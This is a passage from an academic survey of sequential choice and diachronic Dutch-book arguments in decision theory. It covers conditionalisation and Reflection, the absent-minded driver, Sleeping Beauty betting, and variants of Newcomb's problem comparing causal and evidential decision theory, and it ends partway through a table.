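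Another objection is that beliefs held at different times don't have to fit together. A trader can make money by betting with two people who disagree, and that doesn't make either of them irrational. Skyrms answers that the argument is about two things the agent has at the same time, tonight's probabilities and tonight's rule. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, doubts that having a rule commits anyone to valuing bets in a particular way. He might be disposed to feel sure, on hearing that a friend was trying to give up smoking, that the friend would succeed. It doesn't follow that he is now inclined to bet on the success of any friend who tries. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects all such arguments, holding that only single decisions, not sequences of them, can be rational or irrational.

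Briggs argues that a person's earlier and later beliefs should be linked because she uses them to reason and plan over time, which takes more agreement between her successive selves than two strangers need. Conditionalisation supplies that agreement and still lets her change her mind, because it forbids only revision policies that her present beliefs cannot support. This plausibly explains what is wrong with the rule about the wind, since tonight the woman has no reason to think that rain would make strong wind as unlikely as she will then take it to be.

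### Trusting one's later beliefs

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used the same pattern of bets to argue for a stronger principle, which he called Reflection. Write P₀ for an agent's probabilities now and P₁ for her probabilities at some later time. Reflection requires that

P₀(A given that P₁(A) = r) = r.

If she is sure that tomorrow she will give A a probability of 0.7, she must give it 0.7 today. If she is unsure, her probability today must be the average of the probabilities she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she is to have each one. Van Fraassen's Dutch book replaces rain with the proposition that her later probability for A will be r.

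One counterexample to Reflection is Christensen's imaginary drug LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection implies that someone who is certain she is about to take LSQ should already be 99% confident that she can fly. If she isn't, a trader can make a sure profit from her. Suppose she now thinks the probability that she can fly is 0.001. The trader pays her 10 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if she can fly, and after she has taken the drug he sells her an identical ticket for $99. The payouts cancel out, so she loses $98.90. But it would be absurd to avoid this loss by believing in advance that she can fly.

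Forgetting causes the same trouble. In an example from the philosopher William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget what you had for dinner tonight. You will remember only that you eat spaghetti one night in ten, so you will assign a probability of 0.1 to having eaten it tonight. That gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating it. Christensen concludes that common sense often requires people to distrust their future beliefs, and he finds conditionalisation much more plausible than Reflection.

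If the two Dutch books have the same form, a defender of conditionalisation needs to explain why only one of them reveals a fault. Briggs does this by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. The woman who takes LSQ will be incoherent over time, because no evidence will have led her to her new belief. Before she takes it, she is only predicting this correctly. Someone who violates Reflection suspects that she will fail to conditionalise on true evidence, and she may have good reason to suspect it. Briggs proves that Reflection holds for an idealised agent who is certain that she will conditionalise and that whatever she learns will be true.

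Without that certainty, she can correct for the error she expects. In one of Maher's examples, a magician called Persi is about to tell you how a fair coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he reports. You are 90% sure that he knows the result, and otherwise he is guessing. Reflection requires your current probability of heads, given that you will become certain of heads, to be 1. It should instead be 0.95, which is the 0.9 probability that he knows plus half of the remaining 0.1 for a correct guess.

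Reflection can fail without a drug or a lapse of judgement. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius describes a traveller whom monks are taking to Shangri La. They toss a fair coin to choose the route. If it lands heads, he goes by the mountains and remembers them. If it lands tails, he goes by the sea, and the monks replace his memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads. On the mountain path he is certain where he is, but when he arrives he can give a probability of only 0.5 to having come that way, since he would have the same memories in either case. Nobody has altered his memories, and 0.5 is a reasonable response to his situation. Yet his probability has fallen from 1 to 0.5, and updating by conditionalisation can never lower a probability of 1.

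### The absent-minded driver

If an agent can lose information, her plans and acts may seem to conflict even if she foresees everything that will happen. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) devised the standard example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

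He cannot plan to take the second exit, because he can't tell which one it is. If he plans to exit whenever he reaches a junction, he gets 0, and if he plans always to continue, he gets 1. He does better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so his plan is worth

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

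This is greatest when p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

He sets off with this plan and reaches a junction. Drivers who follow the plan reach the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so he gives 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. He now reconsiders. If he again chooses a single probability p for both junctions, its value is

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (p + 4(1 − p)).

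The first bracket is the value of the whole trip, and the second is the value of the trip from the second junction. The sum is greatest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. So he wants to exit more often than he planned. But if he had chosen p = 1/3 in the bar, the plan would have been worth only 1.

The driver's wants have not changed, and he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two reasonable principles. One is that an agent should keep to the best plan unless he learns something new or his tastes change. The other is that at every moment he should maximise his expected payoff given his beliefs.

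If he changes to p = 1/3, his beliefs must change as well, because someone who exits so often is more likely to be at the first junction. The economist Barton Lipman considered a driver who assumes that the probability he chooses now will also apply at any later junction. Such a driver would want to revise every value of p except 4/9 once his beliefs matched it. This stable policy is worth about 1.19, less than the 4/3 he could have had by keeping to his plan.

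Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. At a junction, they argue, the driver can decide only what to do there. What he does at the other junction is not up to him now, so he should hold it fixed at the planned probability of 2/3. Exiting now is worth 0 if he is at the first junction and 4 if he is at the second:

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.

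If he continues at the first junction, he will continue again with probability 2/3 and exit with probability 1/3, which is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If he continues at the second, he gets 1. Continuing now is therefore worth

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The two acts are equally good, so any way of randomising between them is equally good too, including the one he planned. He has no reason to depart from the plan, but no independent reason to follow it either. If he broke the tie by always continuing, he would end up at the motel, so he needs the plan he made at the bar to coordinate what he does at the two junctions. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) similarly argues that the driver's evaluation of his strategy does change on the road, but that the danger of his abandoning it is only apparent.

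This solution depends on his being able to randomise. If he can only plan to exit or to continue, he plans to continue. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, even if he holds his other choice fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest in this version.

In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein also question the assumption that the other choice stays fixed. The driver faces identical circumstances at both junctions, so what he does at one is evidence of what he does at the other. They ask why he should treat a change of mind as a single event that tells him nothing about the rest of the trip. The disagreement resembles the one over Newcomb's problem. Aumann and his colleagues hold fixed what the present act does not cause,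 as a causalist would, while Piccione and Rubinstein object as an evidentialist would.

The reply also describes a way of assigning beliefs, due to Grove and Halpern, that removes the conflict without holding the other choice fixed. Grove and Halpern noticed that under the original plan the driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 at a junction, so at the junction he would refuse an offer he had considered fair an hour before. They compared the usual beliefs with an alternative in which each complete route keeps the probability it had in the bar, and the driver divides that probability equally among the junctions on the route. He then gives probability 2/3 to being at the first junction, compared with 3/5 under the usual beliefs. If he evaluates every plan by the beliefs that go with it, each is worth the same on the road as in the bar, and 2/3 remains the best probability of continuing.

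### Sleeping Beauty's bets

A better-known problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga introduced to the literature in 2000, concerns the choice between these two kinds of belief. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

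"Halfers" answer 1/2. They reason that she was sure on Sunday that she would wake up at least once, so she learns nothing new about the coin by waking. "Thirders" answer 1/3. Elga argued that Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails are equally likely for her, because she cannot tell them apart. If she then learned that it was Monday, heads and tails would be equally likely, since the experimenters could toss the coin after the Monday awakening. The three possibilities must therefore all have the same probability.

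One possible way to settle the matter is to see which answer would lead Beauty to lose money. In 2004, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, a bookie offers Beauty a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. Every time she wakes, he offers her a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If she takes every bet and the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10, for a net loss of $5. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, which is also a net loss of $5.

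A halfer's credences seem to make each of these bets fair, but whether she accepts the one offered on waking depends on her decision theory, because that choice is Newcomb-like. If the coin landed tails, she faces the same offer on another day with the same evidence, and she will almost certainly respond in the same way. Her present choice doesn't cause the other one, but it is strong evidence of it, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. An evidentialist halfer therefore assumes that if she accepts the bet and the coin landed tails, she accepts it twice and loses $20. At even odds the bet is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −$5, so she declines. A causalist halfer holds the other choice fixed and counts only the $10 she could lose today, so she finds the bet fair and loses her money.

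Briggs found a second Dutch book, this one against evidentialist thirders. The Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and each waking bet loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. If Beauty accepts every bet, she again loses $5 however the coin lands. The table shows the value each kind of agent assigns to accepting the waking bet. Where that value is zero, the bookie only needs to add a small sum for her to accept.

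| Decision theory | Probability of heads | Hitchcock's bet | Briggs's bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | 1/2 | $0 | −$7.50 |
| CDT | 1/3 | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| EDT | 1/2 | −$5 | −$5 |
| EDT | 1/3 | −$10 | $0 |

To avoid a sure loss, Beauty must count the second awakening exactly once. A thirder counts it in her beliefs, by giving tails more probability because it brings more awakenings. An evidentialist counts it in her payoffs, by including the result of the bet once for each awakening. An evidentialist thirder therefore counts it twice, and a causalist halfer does not count it at all. Briggs proves that the other two combinations, causalist thirders and evidentialist halfers, are immune to every Dutch book of this kind.

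The bets must not exploit anything that Beauty doesn't know. Suppose a bookie offers her a ticket on Sunday for $15 that pays $30 on heads, and a ticket on Monday for $20 that pays $30 on tails. A thirder seems willing to buy both, which would lose her $5 however the coin lands. But if the bookie makes the second offer only on Mondays and she knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. She then assigns tails a probability of 1/2 and declines. Hitchcock avoids this problem by having the bookie go to sleep and wake with her, under the same drug.

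We therefore can't use the losses to decide between 1/2 and 1/3 without first choosing a decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfers by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for Beauty's situation, so Hitchcock's Dutch book doesn't count against them. Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, calculates the bets the same way but holds that Beauty should not be an evidentialist.

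### A variant with coloured rooms

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, uses a variant of the problem to test the decision theories. Beauty wakes on both days, again with no memory of Monday when she wakes on Tuesday, and only the colour of her room can vary. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

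If she wakes in a white room, there are three equally likely possibilities: it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. The second coin landed on "opposite" in the last two, so she gives that outcome a probability of 2/3. Halfers and thirders should agree on this probability, because each possibility contains exactly one awakening in a white room.

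Before the experiment, the bookie offers a bet that wins 22 if the second coin lands on "grey" and loses 20 otherwise. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers a bet that wins 9 on "opposite" and loses 24 on "grey". If she accepts every bet and the coin lands on "grey", she gets 22 − 24 = −2. If it lands on "opposite", she is offered the second bet twice and gets −20 + 9 + 9 = −2.

Causalists and evidentialists both accept the first bet, which has an expected value of 1. In the white room, a causalist values the second bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and declines it. An evidentialist reasons that the black room is no different in any way that matters, so if she accepts in the white room, she also accepts in the black one. She therefore values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts it. She would accept in a black room for the same reason, so she loses 2 whatever happens.

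She also violates her own plan. Before the experiment, she values a policy of always accepting the second bet at ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3, so she plans to decline it. But when she wakes, accepting looks better whatever the colour of the room. Conitzer traces the error to a biased selection of cases. Once she wakes in a white room, she can rule out the sequence of black on Monday and grey on Tuesday, which is the only sequence in which accepting in a black room loses her money. She therefore counts the gains of her black-room policy but not its losses.

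Briggs's proof that evidentialist halfers are safe does not apply here, because it assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. An evidentialist could escape the Dutch book by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about black rooms. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. He adds that Beauty could learn from a brain scan that a room's colour does not influence her decisions. The Dutch book still succeeds if she is only 99% confident that she would choose the same way in both rooms.

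Conitzer also gives a version without amnesia, replacing the two awakenings with two women who think alike, share a bank account and wake in separate rooms. If both are evidentialists, they lose the same amount as before. Conitzer grants that a sure loss is weaker evidence of irrationality in a pair than in one person, but notes that these two, unlike the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, want exactly the same thing. He accepts that his argument does not seem to apply where an act is evidence of a predictor's forecast or of a brain lesion. He suggests that evidentialists might restrict their theory to such cases, but doubts that they can easily do so coherently.

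## Newcomb's problem announced in advance

Suppose an agent learns on Monday that she will face Newcomb's problem on Wednesday. The predictor, who is 90% reliable, will make the forecast and fill the boxes on Tuesday. She wants only money all week, and she forgets nothing. On Monday someone offers to sell her a device that will make her take only the opaque box on Wednesday, whatever she would prefer to do by then.

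### Before and after the forecast

An evidentialist has no use for the device, because she will take one box anyway. A causalist knows that if she is free on Wednesday, she will take both. But on Monday the prediction has not yet been made, so what she does then can affect it. If the predictor is as reliable about people with the device as about anyone else, buying it raises the probability that the opaque box will contain the million from 0.1 to 0.9. Before the price of the device is subtracted, binding herself is therefore worth $900,000 to her and staying free $101,000, the same values that EDT gives to one-boxing and two-boxing. She will pay up to the difference, $799,000, for the device. A causalist accepts these values on Monday, when her choice can influence the prediction, but rejects them on Wednesday, when her choice is only correlated with it. Once the predictor has filled the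 boxes, she would pay up to $1,000 to have the device removed.

If the predictor made the forecast on Sunday, binding herself on Monday cannot affect it and would only cost her the $1,000 in the transparent box. She would therefore pay up to $1,000 to avoid having the device fitted.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, extends this case to a predictor who makes the forecast before the agent is born. A causalist who can bind herself at any moment of her life still takes both boxes, and usually finds only $1,000. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) counts two-boxing as suboptimal from an "ex ante" perspective, which considers what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. A causalist can agree about what she would have wanted before the forecast and still see no reason to act on it now.

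### The successor a causalist would build

The device controls only one choice. An agent who could change her whole way of deciding could gain more, and Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask what a causalist would change it to. They consider an artificial agent that can rewrite its own program. Someone is about to copy the agent and have it play a Prisoner's Dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

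Before the copying, the agent can rewrite itself to cooperate. The copy will inherit the change, so the rewrite causes both to cooperate and raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2. If the agent misses this chance and gets another after the copying, it declines. Its preferences are the same, but the copy is now a separate agent that the rewrite will not affect, and defecting yields 1 more whatever the copy does.

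Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causalist that can rewrite itself at time t will become an agent that always does what a causal calculation made at t would have favoured. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, this successor takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examines the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined only the original agent and inferred from it what the successor would be like. Any further successors it builds will also use t as their cut-off.

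Someone can exploit this cut-off. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, a researcher has obtained the agent's original program and can release a virus that will cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each, unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million to deactivate it. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows all this and has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides. If the agent were going to use this chance to rule out paying, the researcher could work that out from the original program and would not release the virus.

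But the researcher's forecast depends on a program that the agent can no longer change. A causalist therefore treats the forecast as fixed, like the Sunday prediction. If the virus is coming anyway, an agent unable to pay would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. An agent certain that the researcher expects it to pay would spend up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite that would have protected it.

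*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a rival to both CDT and EDT, summarizes the position that a causalist should give up CDT for future dilemmas but keep it for Newcomb-like problems already under way. Critics of this position find the cut-off arbitrary, because a Sunday prediction and a Tuesday prediction can rest on the same facts about the agent and be equally accurate. For a causalist, the cut-off isn't arbitrary because it marks the limit of what she can influence.

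### Self-recommendation and dynamic consistency

These cases support two complaints against CDT. One is that it does not recommend itself. Skyrms asked in 1982 whether decision theories recommend themselves, and Meacham makes the question precise. A theory is self-recommending for an agent if, by the theory's own standard and given her present beliefs and desires, no other way of choosing would be better for her than following the theory.

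Nobody should expect a theory to pass this test for every agent. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget what they know, change what they value, or stray from the theory, like an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar if she could trust herself not to drink. But none of these exceptions applies to the causalist on Monday, and CDT still ranks taking one box on Wednesday above following CDT. EDT fails the test in other cases, such as when both boxes are transparent. Evidentialists then take both boxes whatever they see, although beforehand they would rather be people who take one.

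In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argues that a decision theory's failure to recommend itself does not always count against it. He imagines a superintelligence that can read your thoughts and will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. Anyone in this situation would change how they decide if they could, but that is no objection to considering consequences in general. He proposes counting such failures only in problems where the payoff depends on what the agent decides, not on how she decides. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons.

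The other complaint, dynamic inconsistency, is harder to establish. If the agent has no device and no way to rewrite herself, she has nothing to decide on Monday, so she cannot pay to thwart her later choice. It is also not obvious that she changes her mind, since on both days she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing. Yudkowsky gives the causalist's defence that she wants to bind herself to influence the predictor, whereas Ulysses binds himself because he expects his preferences to change. Even on Monday, she would say that two-boxing will be the better act once the boxes are full.

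Schwarz's definition gives a less favourable result. If she could settle on a plan on Monday, she would choose one-boxing, because that would influence Tuesday's forecast. But on Wednesday she cannot rationally carry it out. For Schwarz this mismatch need not be a fault, since on Monday she does not control what she does on Wednesday. Without a binding act, on Monday she can only predict her choice, and the correct prediction is that she will take both boxes.

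Yudkowsky responds with a test based on outcomes. Someone who resolves on Monday to take one box, and someone who waits until she sees the boxes to make the same choice, will both usually get the million. If it makes no difference when people decide, a person who pays to decide early has paid for nothing, and her need to pay is a sign of inconsistency. A causalist will answer that it does make a difference, because only the first person caused the million to be there. Yudkowsky recognises that this is the old dispute about Newcomb's problem, and does not claim that his argument settles it.

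He applies the same test to evidentialists. In his example, Newcomb's Soda, an experimenter will give you one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, the other for vanilla. Everyone who drinks the chocolate soda later receives $1 million, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In past trials, 90% of those who ate each flavour had drunk the matching soda. After drinking, an evidentialist eats chocolate, which she values at $900,000, compared with $101,000 for vanilla. Before the experimenter assigns the sodas, committing herself to a flavour would give her no evidence about which soda she will get, so she values a commitment to vanilla at $501,000 and a commitment to chocolate at $500,000. She too would therefore bind herself to an act she will later reject, although only $1,000 is at stake for her.

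### The comparison with economics

Some economists regard this as a familiar problem under another name. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a government that wants the public to expect low inflation. Once people have signed contracts on that expectation, the government can reduce unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster. The public foresees this and expects high inflation, and the government's best option is then to produce it.

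| | Public expects low inflation | Public expects high inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government keeps inflation low | Second best | Worst |
| Government lets inflation rise | Best | Third best |

In 1982, Roman Frydman, Gerald O'Driscoll and Andrew Schotter pointed out that Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The public's expectation corresponds to the prediction, and low inflation corresponds to taking one box. On this view, how many boxes the agent should take depends on when she decides. She should commit to one box if she can do so before the prediction, but take both if she is still free to choose afterwards. Economists often meet such conflicts, and they look for ways to commit, such as an independent central bank, rather than revising the theory of rational choice.

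The comparison explains why a sensible person might pay on Monday and regret it on Wednesday. But it depends on two-boxing being right on Wednesday, which evidentialists deny. An evidentialist wants to take one box on both days, so the conflict comes from the causal way of evaluating acts as well as from the situation. The comparison also doesn't help with the Sunday forecast, because the agent had no chance to commit herself before it, whereas a central bank can commit itself before the public forms next year's expectations. Someone who designs an agent still has to decide what rule it should follow when it reaches the boxes. Committing the agent to one-boxing is a good solution to this problem, but it does not supply a general rule.

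### Acting on the beliefs one will have afterwards

On Monday, causalists and evidentialists agree about the device's value because the purchase comes before the forecast. A proposal by the philosopher Andy Egan would, perhaps unintentionally, make them agree on Wednesday too.

Egan argued in 2007 that an agent should judge her acts by the causal beliefs she will have once she has acted, not by those she has while deliberating. In his example, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator, and she wants to shoot only if she will hit him. She thinks her aim is good, but she knows of a brain lesion that makes people both murderous and bad at aiming. Under CDT, she should shoot, because she now believes she would hit. Egan thinks she should not, because shooting would give her strong evidence that she has the lesion and will miss. More generally, he argues that an agent's later beliefs will rest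 on more information, so she should use them now if she can foresee them.

Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, uses a proof by Gibbard and Harper to show where this leads. Write a → s for "if she did a, s would result". Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT weights each outcome by P(a → s). Egan's proposal replaces this with P(a → s given a). Suppose that she does a. Then it is true that s would result if she did a exactly when s is in fact true. So

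P(a → s given a) = P(a → s, and a) / P(a) = P(s and a) / P(a) = P(s given a),

which is the weight that EDT uses. In Newcomb's problem, Egan's formula therefore favours one-boxing. Egan himself accepts two-boxing there, but this formula does not let him combine that with advising Mary not to shoot.

The result assumes that the agent's probabilities obey the probability axioms, that she conditionalises on her own acts as she would on any other evidence, and that whenever a is true, a → s is true exactly when s is. Gibbard and Harper derived the third assumption partly from a stronger principle, that either s or not-s would result from a. This principle implies that there is a fact about how a fair coin would have landed if someone had tossed it. Lewis rejected that and used conditionals about chances instead, such as "if I tossed it, the chance of heads would be one half". Fusco proves that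 the collapse recurs in Lewis's version.

One reply is that Egan's proposal is a version of the evidentialist's argument, and that causalists should reject it as they do in Newcomb's problem. Fusco prefers to deny that people should conditionalise on statements about what chances an act would produce. Statements about what might happen already seem to be exceptions. If you accept that it might rain, you must give rain a probability above zero, but there is no proposition you could conditionalise on that would always have that effect. Conditionals about chances may likewise constrain beliefs directly. This would protect CDT, but it would limit the rule of conditionalising, which Schwarz includes among his conditions for consistency over time.

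### Satan's Apple

A causalist can also admit that she does badly and blame this on lacking the device. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend this attitude with a case that involves no predictor.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: a half, a quarter, an eighth, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all after two minutes. In Meacham's version, the value of each piece to Eve equals its size, and if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, which has a value of −10 to her. She believes that taking or refusing one piece will not affect whether she takes the others.

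When Satan offers a piece, Eve reasons that if she takes infinitely many of the others, she will lose Eden anyway and may as well have this one too. If she takes only finitely many others, one more will do no harm. Either way, she is better off taking it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and about 0.999 if she had stopped after ten.

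A plan to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because at the next piece she has the same reason to continue. If she could bind herself, she could fix a number in advance. No number is best, since one more piece would always be better, but any large number would let her eat plenty and stay in Eden.

To make Eve's conduct seem less absurd, Arntzenius and colleagues replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Each adviser does the best he can for her, but their combined choices get her expelled. An adviser who thinks the others are like him might refuse his piece because his refusal would be evidence that they will refuse theirs, but Arntzenius and colleagues, as causalists, reject this reasoning. They conclude that Eve makes no mistake at any point, and that she suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is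 irrational. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* finds the case more troubling, because repeated dominance reasoning puts Eve in much the same position as someone with intransitive preferences. A trader could run a money pump on her even though none of her preferences is obviously defective.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham turns their defence into a general rule, the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if the result arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

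Meacham distinguishes two senses of "binding". In the first, an agent who can bind herself has extra options: at every choice node she can directly choose the outcome that a given strategy would have produced, as Ulysses does when he chooses the mast. In the second, she has no extra options but has enough willpower to carry out whatever she plans, like a resolute chooser. Meacham argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must mean the first, because willpower cannot help an agent who always follows standard decision theory. If the theory forbids a planned act when the time comes, she can't carry out the plan without abandoning the theory.

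The principle would excuse a lot of wasteful behaviour. Meacham discusses a traveller halfway between Damascus and Aleppo who believes that Death is waiting in whichever city a very reliable forecast said he would go to. As he approaches one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns round. Each city is an hour away, and he has five hours before nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert. If he follows CDT, he will wander back and forth for four hours and then go to the nearer city. If he could have bound himself to a choice, he would have gone straight to one of them.

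The principle would not help causalists with Newcomb's problem if the forecast came before they were born, because they lose in that case even when they can bind themselves. Evidentialists could use the principle to excuse their losses when the boxes are transparent, since before looking, they would bind themselves to taking only one box.

Meacham rejects the principle because adding binding options creates a different decision problem. If a theory leads people to disaster in one situation, showing that they would have been fine in another does not defend it. He compares adding binding options to suggesting that the traveller toss a coin to choose his city. If Death cannot predict the toss, the traveller has an even chance of survival, but a traveller with no coin still has to decide what to do. A coin would be useful, as would omniscience, but we still judge theories by what they tell people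 who have neither.

Wells adds that the principle cannot explain why followers of one theory do worse than followers of another when neither group can bind itself, because both groups share that inability. He discusses such a problem, in which evidentialists pay to avoid free information and causalists do not.

Wells and Meacham both accept the weaker principle that a bad result does not count against any particular decision theory if no theory can avoid it without binding. This principle does not excuse Eve's bad result, because Meacham can describe rules that keep her in Eden without binding, such as doing what she would have bound herself to do.

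It also does not excuse the causalist who pays $799,000 on Monday, since an evidentialist gets the same chance of a million without paying, by taking one box on Wednesday. The causalist has to rely on the reply, which Wells develops, that one-boxers are richer only because the predictor gave them better opportunities. This reply is easier to accept if the predictor made the forecast on Sunday. If the forecast is on Tuesday, the predictor has not yet settled the causalist's opportunities on Monday, and the choice she expects to make on Wednesday threatens to make them poor.

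## Newcomb's problem followed by a bet on the predictor

A causalist who buys the device on Monday can say that she is influencing a prediction the predictor has not yet made. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, devised a problem called Newcomb Insurance (*Evidence, Decision and Causality*, 2014) in which she cannot say this, because she makes both of her choices after the prediction. Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* (2021) changes the amounts so that a causalist can lose money for certain.

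In Spencer's version, the transparent box holds $10. The opaque box holds $50 if the predictor predicted one-boxing, and a bill for $50, which the agent must pay, if the predictor predicted two-boxing. After she has taken one box or both, but before she looks into the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on the predictor wins her $25 if the prediction was right and loses her $75 if it was wrong. A bet against the predictor wins her $75 if the prediction was wrong and loses her $25 if it was right. She knows all this from the start.

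| Plan | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box, bet on the predictor | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet against the predictor | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet on the predictor | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet against the predictor | $135 | −$65 |

If she takes one box and bets against the predictor, the bet works as insurance because it pays out if the box holds a bill, and she gains $25 either way. If she takes both boxes and bets on the predictor, she loses $15 either way.

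### How a causalist reaches the sure loss

Suppose that the predictor is 90% reliable and that the agent starts out thinking the $50 and the bill equally likely. A sophisticated causalist begins with the bet. Whichever boxes she has taken, betting on the predictor will be worth

0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 75 = 15,

and betting against the predictor will be worth −15. She will therefore bet on the predictor, as an evidentialist would.

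Knowing this, she turns to the boxes. Taking both will cost her $15. Her choice does not affect what is in the opaque box, so she keeps the probabilities even when she evaluates taking one:

½ × 75 − ½ × 125 = −25.

She takes both boxes, bets on the predictor and loses $15, although she could have had $25 for certain. She would do the same if the probability of the $50 were anything below 0.55.

An evidentialist values taking one box and then betting on the predictor at 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 125 = 55, so she takes one box. The two theories differ only about the boxes. While the causalist is choosing between them, she gives the bill a probability of 0.5 whichever act she considers. Once she has taken both, she gives it 0.9 and bets accordingly. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) faults CDT because the evidence the causalist ignores while choosing the boxes becomes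 relevant to her next decision as soon as she has chosen. He blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, which lets them disregard connections an observer would see.

### From single acts to sequences

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed used the problem mainly to attack the simplest argument for two-boxing, which is that a one-boxer knows she could have had $1,000 more. Weirich (2015), reviewing the book, states the principle behind that argument, that an option is irrational if you know that it makes you worse off, given your situation, than some identifiable alternative would have. Ahmed then formulates the same principle for sequences, so that a sequence of choices is irrational if you know that it makes you worse off than some identifiable alternative sequence would have.

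The causalist in Spencer's version violates the principle for sequences, since she knows that one-boxing and betting against the predictor would leave her $40 better off. Ahmed argues that whatever motivates the principle for single acts also motivates the one for sequences. If it is irrational to settle for less than you know you could have had, he sees no reason why it should matter whether getting more would have taken one choice or two. A causalist who rejects the principle for sequences therefore has no motive for accepting dominance in Newcomb's problem.

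Evidentialists violate the principle for sequences too. Someone who takes one box and bets on the predictor could have had $60 more, whatever is in the opaque box, by making the opposite choice both times. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that Ahmed acknowledges this. It does not harm Ahmed's argument, because he only needs to show that "you could have done better" is no reason to prefer CDT. The causalist's conduct looks worse than the evidentialist's because she accepts a guaranteed loss when a guaranteed gain was available, while the evidentialist expects to win $55. The principle cannot explain this difference, since both violate it.

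### A prisoner's dilemma between two selves

Spencer thinks the causalist's loss is compatible with perfect rationality. He treats the two stages as a game between an earlier self, who chooses the boxes, and a later self, who places the bet. Each cell below gives the value of a combination of their choices, calculated first with the earlier self's probabilities and then with the later self's.

| | Bet on the predictor | Bet against the predictor |
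| --- | --- | --- |
| One box | −25, 55 | 25, 25 |
| Both boxes | −15, −15 | 35, −45 |

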